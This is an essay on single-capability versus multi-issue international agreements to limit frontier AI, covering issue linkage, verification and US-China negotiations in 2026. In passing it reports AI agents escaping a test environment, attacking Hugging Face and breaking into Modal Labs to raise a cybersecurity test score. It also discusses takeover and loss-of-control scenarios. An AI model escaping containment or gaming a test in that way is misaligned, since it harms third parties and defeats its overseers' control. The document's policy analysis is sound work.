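# Single-capability and multi-issue agreements to limit frontier AI

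## What the two kinds of agreement are

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. States that want to limit it together can try for one of two kinds of agreement. The obligations in a single-capability agreement cover only one dangerous capability. A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could cause mass harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon or running cyberattacks unaided. In a multi-issue agreement, the parties settle several issues together, and no term binds anyone until they have settled all of them. Those issues may be other harms from AI, or they may include the chip trade, tariffs and military security.

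Much of the recent debate concerns one capability, automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems. People call it recursive self-improvement when each model helps build a stronger successor. A common argument for dealing with this capability alone is that narrow talks go faster and more reliably than broad ones. That argument combines several claims, and "narrow" has more than one meaning in it.

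### Where a limit could take hold

Developers of a frontier model research how to train it, train it on very large numbers of specialised chips, test it, and then deploy it inside the company or to customers. Governments could limit any of these steps. They could cap the computing power used for training or control the supply of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) traces the idea of controlling chips to the control of fissile material. Governments could also restrict some kinds of research, such as experiments that AI systems design and run with no human in charge, require outside tests, or forbid the release of a model that fails them. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, combined several of these measures in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Under his proposal, models above a threshold of computing power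 would undergo mandatory third-party testing for risks including automated research, and the government could block unsafe releases. The threshold only determines which models need testing, and the limit itself applies to deployment.

Debate over limiting frontier AI picked up in 2026. That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late July staff of several rival companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September Amodei called for slower progress now, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and that a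 more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan does not ask for a halt to training, and it ranges from commitments by single companies to coordination between states. The leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026). Martin sees the companies in a prisoner's dilemma, since none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it. Governments could provide that assurance at home through regulation, but across borders they would need some kind of agreement.

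### Scope, depth, membership and legal form

Scope is the set of issues that an agreement covers. The term comes from research on how states design international institutions. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats scope as one of five features that vary between institutions. Its examples range from the narrow 1965 deal between the United States and Canada on trade in cars to the broad Antarctic Treaty System, which covers scientific, economic and political matters. The paper rejects any single scale from "weaker" to "stronger" institutions because it would combine several separate features into one number. That warning also applies to AI, where people often call a proposal narrow when they mean that it requires little.

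An agreement's depth is how far it requires a party to depart from what that party would have done anyway. A narrow agreement can be very deep. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations after the Second World War, covered only atomic energy, but few agreements of any breadth have required as much. Nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organisation which, in Hatz's summary, would have controlled the raw materials and held a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity.

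Membership is a separate matter, since a rule on one capability could bind two states or all of them. Koremenos and colleagues give a practical reason to let many in: states left outside may evade or undermine the rules. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also favors wider membership, and disagrees with Amodei's preference for starting among democracies. It argues that a closed group will struggle to achieve either verification (checking that other parties comply) or legitimacy. But each added party brings its own interests, and a bargain between two governments has to satisfy fewer people.

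Agreements also vary in legal form, from a ratified treaty to something two leaders say after a meeting. In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding on military AI that Donald Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 does not appear in any written statement.

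A text can be wide in scope and membership but have no binding force and little depth. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), endorsed by 22 leaders. Its wide scope covers safety testing before deployment, common standards, shared reports of serious incidents, and a possible new United Nations institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of capability. Its membership is also wide, although the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list. The call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds. It lacks depth because the organisers chose not to ask for any slowdown or pause, as the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *22 χώρες ζητούν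 διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Since the call asks little of governments, its quick success in gathering signatures is not evidence that broad agreements are easy to reach.

Likewise, a quick agreement on a single issue does not prove that narrow scope made it quick. If two states sign a vague declaration on one AI risk after a month of talks, they may have been quick because they had only one subject, because there were only two of them, or because the declaration required nothing of them. A fair test of scope has to compare agreements of similar depth and membership, and few past agreements can be paired this closely.

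### From one capability to a bargain over trade

Several designs fall between the two extremes, and some are hard to classify. The simplest is a rule about one capability, such as a ban on AI systems carrying out AI research unless a human approves each experiment.

A design can also have one purpose and many controls. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues for an international ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans. The proposal has a single aim and extreme depth. But nobody can inspect a system that does not exist yet, so governments would have to enforce the ban by controlling what is needed to build one, presumably chips, large training runs and some research. The agreement would therefore not be narrow for a company such as a chip manufacturer.

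Koremenos and colleagues admit that issues have no natural boundaries, and they offer no general rule for dividing them. Trade in all commodities might be one issue, or farm goods and manufactures might be two. They say the problem eases when negotiators add matters that they could clearly have handled separately, or that nobody had linked before. This gives a usable test for AI agreements. Chip inspections that serve only to check a ban on automated research belong to the ban. A promise to lift tariffs is a second issue, since the two governments could settle it on its own.

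Other proposals put several prohibitions into one text. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly, asks governments for international prohibitions on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to allow. It endorses no particular list, but according to CoinGeek its examples include handing nuclear launch authority to AI, weapons that kill without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Such a text would be a package if states had to accept all of it, and a state unwilling to give up its surveillance programme could then delay the rule on nuclear launch. If states could accept the ban on nuclear delegation and decline the one on surveillance, the text would amount to several single-capability agreements.

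The type of agreement furthest from a single-capability one is a bargain in which one side accepts limits on AI and receives something of another kind in return. Such a bargain relies on issue linkage, which makes agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. The link is often a side payment, a benefit on another matter for a party that would lose from the main bargain. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, which offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal that Hatz describes, applies the idea to AI. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits broadly, and together they would restrict the supply of essential inputs to states that stayed out.

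A state can use a threat instead of a concession to secure an agreement. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. The United States would give up the throttling in return for pacing. The signed agreement might then set out the limits on AI without mentioning the threat. Every package involves linkage, but states can also link issues without writing a package. Narrow successes are therefore hard to count, because an agreement that looks narrow on paper may have depended on pressure or favours elsewhere.

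Negotiators cannot always choose to limit an agreement to a single issue. In the talks on the Law of the Sea, jurisdiction over ocean territory could not be separated from fishing rights and the coastal environment, so the parties had to deal with them together. Issues may be similarly hard to separate in AI, a general-purpose technology in which the same chips and much of the same research serve both harmless and dangerous ends.

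### What "faster and more reliably" means

The claim for narrow talks contains four separate claims, each of which can be measured:

- the chance that talks, once begun, end in an agreement;
- the time they take to get there;
- compliance, meaning whether the parties then do what they promised;
- duration, or how long the agreement stays in force.

An invented case shows how these measures can diverge. Two states agree after five months that a human must approve every experiment an AI system runs in AI research, but they provide for no inspections. Within a year, laboratories in one state are approving ten thousand experiments at a time with a single click. Neither government withdraws, and the treaty stays in force for twenty years. Although it limits almost nothing, the treaty does well on the first two measures and very well on duration.

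Each of these measures can mislead. Estimating the chance of success requires counting the talks that failed, which leave no treaty to study. Average negotiating time covers only talks that finished, so a kind of negotiation that usually collapses can still look quick. High compliance may mean only that the agreement required little, since a state can easily keep a promise to do what it was already doing. A short life does not always indicate failure. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements typically ran for five to seven years by design, after which the parties had to negotiate again.

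There is also reason to expect the measures to conflict. Koremenos and colleagues separate the distribution problem (parties prefer different deals among several possible ones) from the enforcement problem (parties are tempted to cheat on a deal once it is made). Bargaining over distribution is harder when the parties expect to live with the result for a long time, so terms built to last should take longer to agree, other things being equal. Limiting the agenda to one capability might shorten the bargaining but leave the temptation to cheat unchanged. A side payment could add months of bargaining but give each side something to lose by cheating.

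### The positions in dispute

Some advocates want to act on one capability first. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, takes a similar position. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, Brakel (2026) urges countries to press companies, without waiting for a treaty, to immediately limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe. Meanwhile, he wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a later deal including both China and the United States.

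Others hold that an agreement on AI alone offers too little to the state that is behind. Goldstein and Salib's premise that China will not accept permanent second place gives this view some support, although they propose a threat rather than a wider bargain. The worry has a precedent in the Soviet Union's rejection of the Baruch Plan. On one reading that Hatz reports, the Soviets rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. If the objection is right, negotiators need to include several issues to make a limit on AI worth signing for both sides.

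A planned sequence is a middle course between the two kinds of agreement. The parties start small and intend from the outset to go further, perhaps through an interim agreement, which is limited, temporary and meant to make room for a larger one. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recommends a US-China working group on one or two tractable subjects, starting with exchanges of information that require little of either side and moving on to closer cooperation. He would leave out export controls because the two governments already discuss them in economic channels.

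The last position is that states should accept no binding limit. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks, voluntary norms and crisis channels, but advises the United States not to sign anything enforceable, because compliance would be very hard to check and a limit would then hold back only the party that honoured it. VOA reported that Trump also said the United States opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology. R Street's compliance objection would apply to a single-capability treaty as much as to a multi-issue one, unless that capability proved easier to verify.

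## The case for limiting one dangerous capability first

People who favour a narrow start tend to doubt that the United States and China can agree on much. In Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University says that a comprehensive deal is probably not the best place to begin, but that a narrower agenda could succeed, perhaps one that starts from shared concerns about AI models and agents going rogue. Two days before the September summit, Campbell (2026) wrote in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the leaders might have an opening to cooperate on its most dangerous risks. A May column in Townhall proposed that the two countries keep competing, with guardrails on weaponisation and runaway AI.

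*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes, makes the argument from history. It claims that states "almost never begin by negotiating a comprehensive governance regime for a new technology". Instead, it says, they start with practical risk reduction and build on it, as they did in civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, though it doesn't examine any of these cases. The Baruch Plan is an exception, because the United States opened with a comprehensive scheme for atomic energy, but the plan's failure supports the article's advice.

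The article's proposal covers four risks rather than a single capability: escalation through cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. It is "narrow" in the sense that it is limited to this short list of dangers and leaves out trade and chips. Governments would give special attention to models trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations or more, test them before release, and require companies to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

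### The arithmetic of a package

Part of the case for starting with one issue is that each added issue can make an agreement less likely. Suppose negotiators have an 80% chance of settling any given issue, the outcomes are independent, and a package fails unless they settle every issue in it. A package of n issues then has a 0.8ⁿ chance of success, which is about 51% for three issues and 33% for five. For a package of five to have an 80% chance, negotiators would need about a 96% chance of settling each issue.

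The 80% figure is only an illustration, and a single issue can easily have worse odds. If an agreement on one capability had a 30% chance of success, the five-issue package in the example would be slightly more likely to succeed.

The calculation also applies only where the parties have made agreement on any issue depend on agreement on all of them. If they could sign a separate agreement on each issue, they would have a 99.97% chance of settling at least one of five independent issues, and would settle four on average. The calculation is therefore an argument against linking the issues in this way, which a long agenda does not require.

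The unstated assumption is that the issues are independent and that none helps to settle another. Suppose instead that every issue gets settled when general relations are good, which is 80% of the time, and that none does otherwise. Each issue still has an 80% chance, but so does the package of five. Even if each issue's chance stays at 80%, the chance for a package of three can be anywhere between 40% and 80%, depending on how far the issues succeed and fail together.

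The odds change more if settling one issue helps to settle another. Suppose a limit on automated AI research has a 30% chance of agreement on its own, because one government expects to lose by it. A tariff cut has an 80% chance, and if negotiators agree on it, the limit's chance rises to 70%. Both then succeed 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), nearly twice as often as the limit alone. A bitter quarrel over the added issue would instead lower the limit's chances. The case for a narrow agreement therefore depends on whether extra issues would make the main one easier or harder to settle.

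### Fewer vetoes, a clearer line and one thing to inspect

Each added issue also brings in more people who can block an agreement. Including chips requires the consent of trade officials, and including military AI requires that of the armed forces. Several Chinese agencies already share oversight of AI, and according to Hindustan Times this makes it harder for American officials to work out whom to negotiate with. A narrower agreement might involve fewer agencies. China could also address the problem without a narrower agreement. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University thinks it may set up a Communist Party "leading group" on AI, a type of body that centralises decisions across agencies.

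The same reasoning applies to domestic opponents, though less well. When Semafor asked US senators about AI talks with China, the Republican James Lankford supported dialogue leading to "some kind of international agreement". The Democrat Richard Blumenthal said he did not see the path at present and doubted Beijing's trustworthiness. Treaty ratification needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a senator who distrusts Beijing has the same reason to vote no whether the treaty covers one capability or five.

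Advocates also want a limit that both the American and Chinese publics can understand. The best evidence that one exists is that a US congressman and a Chinese state adviser support nearly the same limit. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, has called for a US-China treaty to ban recursive self-improvement. In IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, he describes the target as "AI that can train itself" and says that banning it should not be controversial. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, recently told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement.

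The agreement may be only on wording, not on what the words mean. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" in military systems, so that the US and China cannot use the same language to justify different degrees of machine autonomy. "Without human involvement" could also be interpreted differently by each country.

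The case also assumes that inspectors looking for one activity would need less access, and learn fewer secrets, than inspectors checking several. Khanna wants the treaty to include monitoring of the leading laboratories. He has asked the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI whether they would accept inspections by a non-governmental agency, according to Financiarul's *DeepSeek, Alibaba și Moonshot AI primesc cereri privind siguranța sistemelor*. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, rejects the whole idea. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His objection would also defeat a broad package. A narrow agreement has the advantage only if inspectors can observe the one activity without examining everything around it.

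### Keeping AI apart from trade and Taiwan

The last premise is that talks on a shared danger should not depend on disputes over tariffs, chips or Taiwan. Catherine Thorbecke argues this in *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a Bloomberg Opinion column published in The Korea Times. "Existential risks can't become bargaining chips," she writes. She opposes any package deal and wants each side to be able to see what the other fears from AI and what it is doing about it. One of her reasons is that tying safety talks to chip controls would feed Chinese suspicion. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

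Brookings would also exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks, but it wants a modest exchange of technical practice with no negotiated limits. People who want very different results can therefore agree on a narrow agenda.

The weeks before the September 2026 summit show what can happen when AI talks are not insulated from other disputes. American officials had hoped for at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi arrived. After many delays, the two sides instead discussed AI in a meeting on trade and other matters between the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American competitors, a practice called distillation. China's commerce ministry defended the practice and threatened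 to retaliate if the United States penalised Chinese laboratories. According to Hindustan Times, bolder hopes faded that day. A crisis over Taiwan could presumably also set back AI talks that are tied to the wider relationship. But the September quarrel was about AI, so keeping tariffs off the agenda would not have prevented it.

Beijing would also have to accept the separation. It has often asked Washington to ease export controls on chips as a condition for talking about AI. But an adviser to the Chinese government says Beijing may no longer feel the need to link the two, because Chinese laboratories have released a run of impressive models since April.

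Some Americans who want a narrow agenda would still put pressure on China outside the talks. Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, wants talks focused exclusively on safety. His *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* pairs them with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls, which he thinks would eventually make China willing to accept limits. Salib's threat of throttling is similar. Under either plan, Beijing would have little reason to treat chips and AI safety as separate subjects.

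### What the advocates of 2026 asked for

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a simple deal in a September interview with Fortune: "This is like a one-page document." Its terms would still be fairly broad. When asked whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would be enough, Altman said it probably would not (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). He would include rules on development, testing and the monitoring of alignment standards before anyone proceeds (alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend). The United States and China, or an international body, would provide oversight so that neither country could break the rules or concentrate power for itself.

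He starts from the premises that each country fears the other will reach superintelligence first, and that neither should risk losing control of AI to win. One page could state those principles, but it could hardly settle who inspects a laboratory or which test results would stop a project. Negotiators would probably spend most of their time on those questions.

Khanna's treaty is much closer to a single-capability agreement. He argues that China does not want to lose control of its models either, and that self-improving AI is a bigger risk to China because its society is more closed. In a letter to Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, he wrote that Chinese and American interests differ sharply on many matters, but that neither country gains if humanity loses control of its own destiny. He also says that nobody can yet build the system he wants to ban. Governments that agreed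 to a ban now would therefore give up only a possible future system, which should be easier to accept than giving up one they already have.

At home, Khanna is planning a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist and add criminal penalties, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). He does not expect the treaty soon. As an intermediate step, he proposes a working group of American and Chinese experts to draft safety recommendations and ways to check compliance, so even under his own plan the narrow treaty would have to wait for preparatory work.

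The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which employees of rival AI companies published on 28 July, also focuses on automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and both their companies endorsed it. The signers focus on automated AI research because leading companies believe they could be close to achieving it, and it might accelerate progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

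The letter does not propose a treaty, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a stop or a pause either. Its scope is unclear because the request mentions automated AI development, but an earlier sentence says the world lacks the tools to pace "frontier-wide progress", which could mean the whole field.

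Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI, complained that readers could take the letter's phrase "emerging risks" to mean today's security problems when the signers meant the end of humanity. thezvi replied in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the ambiguity was intentional and correct, because it let people sign without endorsing one view of the danger. A treaty would have to be more specific about its subject, so the number of signatures is weak evidence that the signers agree on a limit.

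### Choosing the capability

The choice of which capability to limit first depends on how much both governments want the limit, how much military advantage they would give up, and how badly other countries could suffer without it. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Capability | Shared interest in a limit | Military value | Possible harm to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Mixed: both fear losing control, and both want the lead | Very high | Worldwide if control fails |
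| Help with biological weapons | Strong where terrorists are concerned | Low | Very high, since disease crosses borders |
| Autonomous cyberattack | Partial: both fear accidents and the spread of the tools | High | High for companies and public services |
| Self-replication | Probably strong, but governments have said little | Low if nobody controls the copies | Uncertain, possibly very high |
| AI control of nuclear launch | Strong | Low | Catastrophic |

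AI help with biological weapons is a good candidate for a first limit because the limit would mainly restrict outsiders rather than the United States or China. McGuire doubts that Beijing would negotiate in good faith, but he accepts that a non-state actor with an AI-designed weapon "could pose catastrophic risks to both". GCSP reports that in May Bessent spoke of a protocol between the two governments to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

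The obstacle is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* notes that nobody can monitor or revoke their use. Chinese companies rely on open models to win users abroad, so strict access rules might hurt them more than they hurt their American rivals.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the attack was ordered. Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for AI incidents. Both proposals would restrict how a state uses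 the capability but let the state keep it.

Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, writes in The Indian Express that a stricter limit is unlikely because both governments would presumably value AI that finds vulnerabilities or strengthens their own operations. Neither, however, wants it to spread to malicious actors. He expects more from crisis communication, common testing methods, and identity checks on users of powerful models. AI agents have already harmed third parties. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into another company, Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

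Self-replication, in which an AI system copies itself to other machines, usually comes up as part of a broader worry about losing control. The closest item on GCSP's list is autonomous systems that operators cannot reliably predict or control, a risk the article calls the most debated and the hardest to define. Neither army would gain from software it cannot recall. But attackers have long used self-spreading code, and a ban would have to distinguish an AI copying itself from a program that people released on purpose.

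Of the capabilities that might be limited first, automated AI research worries the companies' own staff most. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, compares AI's ability to create better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". The speed he fears would also give a large advantage to any state that kept the capability while its rival gave it up. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Chinese laboratories are as focused on superintelligence as American ones. McGuire estimates that China is eight months behind the United States and thinks it is extremely unlikely to accept any meaningful constraint on closing that gap.

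AI control of nuclear launch is the easiest case, and the only one on which the two presidents had a joint position by the end of 2024. Jiang wants an explicit red line against AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI agreements may have more potential in the nuclear domain than in other areas. The two governments jointly announced climate targets in 2014, so China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* overstates the 2024 understanding when it calls it more than they had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years.

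McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that this success will not be repeated. He calls the 2024 commitment sensible, but writes that among national security uses of AI "nuclear is likely a class of one". He sees no other military capability for which the United States and China would willingly forgo the advantages of AI. His argument is weaker for biological weapons, where the two governments would mostly be restraining terrorists, but much stronger for cyberattack, and for automated research if governments come to see it as a source of military power. So an 80% chance of success might be realistic for nuclear launch but far too high for the capability that Khanna wants to ban.

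## The case for negotiating several issues together

A government that expects to lose from a limit on automated AI research has no reason to sign it, even if the agenda is short. Negotiators can weaken the limit until that government accepts it, or offer something else it wants. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, analysed such offers as trade. They wrote that most of the prominent linkage proposals of their day seemed to come from countries that dominated one issue and wanted to extend that power to others. Drawing on the economics of exchange, they added mutual gain as another motive. If each government gives way on the issue it cares less about, both can gain from the bargain, even though each half of it would fail alone.

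Trading concessions across issues works only if the governments rank the issues differently. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of environmental agreements, which often include development and technology because poorer countries must take part but care less about the environment. They expect states to widen an agreement's scope when the parties are numerous and unlike one another, when a few parties would get most of the benefit while others bear the burden, and when the temptation to cheat is strong. These are theoretical conjectures that they left for case studies to test. The uneven burden most resembles the situation in AI, because a limit that preserves countries' current positions hurts the country in second place more than the leader.

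*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) treats the agenda as something negotiators choose. Its central idea is the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. Adding an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but adding or removing one can also shrink or destroy it. Sometimes changing the agenda only lets the stronger side take more.

### A worked example

Suppose a limit on one AI capability is worth +4 to the leading state and −1 to the follower, compared with no agreement. The leader keeps its position and worries less about an accident, while the follower loses a way of catching up. Relaxed chip controls are worth −2 to the leader and +3 to the follower. A limit on military AI is worth −3 to each.

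| Agreement | Leading state | Follower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit alone | +4 | −1 | Follower refuses |
| Relaxed chip controls alone | −2 | +3 | Leader refuses |
| Capability limit and relaxed chip controls | +2 | +2 | Both sign |
| The same, plus the military limit | −1 | −1 | Both refuse |

Linking the issues makes an agreement possible in the third row of the table but prevents one in the fourth. If negotiators had started with all three issues, they could still have reached an agreement by dropping the military one. The leader could also have paid the follower in money, but chips are a better offer here because the leader loses 2 by providing them and the follower gains 3.

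Two governments are unlikely to add a term that they both know would hurt them, unless a third state or a domestic group insists on it. A more likely mistake is for the leader to ask for a term worth +1 to itself and −3 to the follower. The term would raise the leader's total to +3 but lower the follower's to −1, so the follower would reject the deal.

The example also assumes that the values can be added together. With chips and AI this may not hold, because relaxed controls would give the follower more of the hardware it needs to break the limit in secret. If fear of such cheating cut the limit's value to the leader from +4 to +1, the two-part package would be worth −1 to the leader and would fail. Sebenius warns that unforeseen connections between issues, the burden of negotiating, and the amount each side has to know about the other can all upset this kind of calculation. The follower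 has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much a limit would hurt it, and nobody can look up the true figure.

Linking issues might also help an agreement get past a legislature. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) models a president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. Each policy is a point on a scale from 0 to 1. On two separate issues, the foreign government wants 0, the president wants 0.5 and Congress wants 1. Current policy is at 0.75 on one issue and 0.25 on the other. Congress blocks any reduction from 0.75, and the foreign government blocks any increase from 0.25, so neither policy changes. If the president proposes 0.5 on both issues together, Congress and the foreign government each lose 0.25 on one issue and gain 0.25 on the other, and in the model both accept.

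The opponents accept because the model measures straight-line distance across the two issues, which puts each opponent 0.71 from its ideal, compared with 0.79 before. If the model added the two gaps together instead, they would be as well off as before and have no reason to agree. A package of this sort therefore needs governments or legislators who dislike one very bad outcome more than two moderately bad ones. For example, a senator may be willing to accept a modest limit on AI and modest chip sales, but not a large concession on either.

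### Making cheating cost more

Linking issues might also help an agreement last. Koremenos and colleagues give the example of American tariffs on European wine, which domestic pressure might push the United States to impose if it did not expect Europe to retaliate against American beef. Similarly, a state that secretly broke a limit on automated AI research could lose its chip imports as well as the benefits of the limit.

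In an invented example, the follower gets 2 a year from the package and values each year's benefit at 80% of the previous year's. If it broke the research limit, it would gain 6 once, but the leader would then find out and end the whole package. The follower would lose future benefits worth 2 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 8, so it does better by complying. Under a narrower agreement worth 1 a year, it would lose only 4, so it would cheat.

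But a state that expects to lose all the agreement's benefits for breaking one promise may as well break them all at once, so adding an issue strengthens the agreement only if the state stands to lose more on that issue than it could gain by cheating there too. Once the follower has imported the chips, the leader can't take them back, so a large delivery in the first year would do little to deter cheating in the fifth. The leader would have to release chips in instalments, or offer something it can withdraw, such as access to computing power in its own data centres. It would also have to detect any violation and be willing to give up its own share of the package in response.

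The argument is weakest for automated AI research. Linkage deters a state from cheating for a small or moderate advantage. But if a government believed that secret research would give it a decisive and permanent lead, the gain from cheating might be 50 instead of 6, and no plausible amount of trade would outweigh it.

### Hostages, signals and delay

Koremenos and colleagues argue that states do not link every issue together because broad agreements have drawbacks. A party can hold up the part that everyone wants until it gets concessions on another. Failure on one issue can also end cooperation on the others. For example, a dispute over chip deliveries could end a limit on AI research that both governments still wanted.

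From 1969 to 1972, Richard Nixon sought limits on Japanese textile exports, against the advice of the State Department and his own economic advisers. He got them by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since the Second World War. Musgrave thinks that linkage between unequal allies often works like this, with the stronger state making an offer that the weaker one can hardly refuse. Nixon had similar leverage over Taiwan, Hong Kong and South Korea, whose textiles similarly threatened American producers, but he refused to use it. Musgrave concludes that a president's independence may matter more for resisting linkage than for forcing it.

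The United States has no comparable hold over China, which doesn't depend on American protection. Still, the Okinawa case helps explain why a government might see an offer to link AI safety to chips as a threat. It also shows that linkage can produce a signed agreement without the mutual gains Tollison and Willett had in mind.

An offer to link issues can also look like weakness, as James Morrow argued in 1992. Trager responds in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) with a model in which states lose nothing by talking. One state makes demands over two issues, another decides what to concede, and the first then chooses whether to fight or, in another reading of the model, whether to sign. With only one issue, the other state would learn nothing from a demand, because even a state that cared little about the issue would make it. With two issues, a state that asks for only one gives up a chance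 of getting the other, which makes its demand more believable.

In Trager's numerical example, a state that cares strongly about only one issue can say so and get it, which is worth 45 points. It does worse by bluffing that both are vital, which gives it a 64% chance of winning both, worth 50 points, and a 36% chance of a war worth 20, for an average of 39.2. Telling the truth raises the other side's estimate of the chance that it would fight over that issue from 60% to 100%. Even a claim that both issues are vital raises the other side's estimate that this is true from 36% to 69%.

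On this reasoning, if the United States insisted on a limit to automated research and openly made concessions on chips, China would learn how much the limit mattered to the United States. If the limit were the only subject of negotiation, China might dismiss the same demand as an attempt to stay ahead. Trager admits, however, that Morrow's worry can come true. If each side sees any offer of compromise as weakness, neither will make one, and neither will have the experience that could correct the belief.

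Delay is the most obvious drawback of negotiating several issues together. According to Trager, a dispute over whether prisoners had to go home was a major reason the talks to end the Korean War went two years without a settlement. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, however, the two sides bargained over Soviet missiles in Cuba, American missiles in Turkey and a pledge not to invade the island, and they settled within two weeks. The danger of nuclear war was a large part of why they settled so fast, so the crisis is poor evidence that multi-issue talks are quick, but it does show that three issues need not take years to settle when leaders are frightened enough.

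Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, identify another drawback, which matters most when many states are involved. A public good, such as a safer climate or a lower risk of an AI disaster, benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it. Linking a public good to an economic agreement can lead more countries to contribute to it, but can also reduce the number that cooperate economically. If chip-producing countries had to accept limits on AI in order to join a trade arrangement, some might stay out. Whether linkage is worthwhile depends on whether losing contributions to the public good would do more harm than losing economic cooperation. Musgrave reports that statistical studies of linkage have had mixed results.

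### Wright's case for wider engagement

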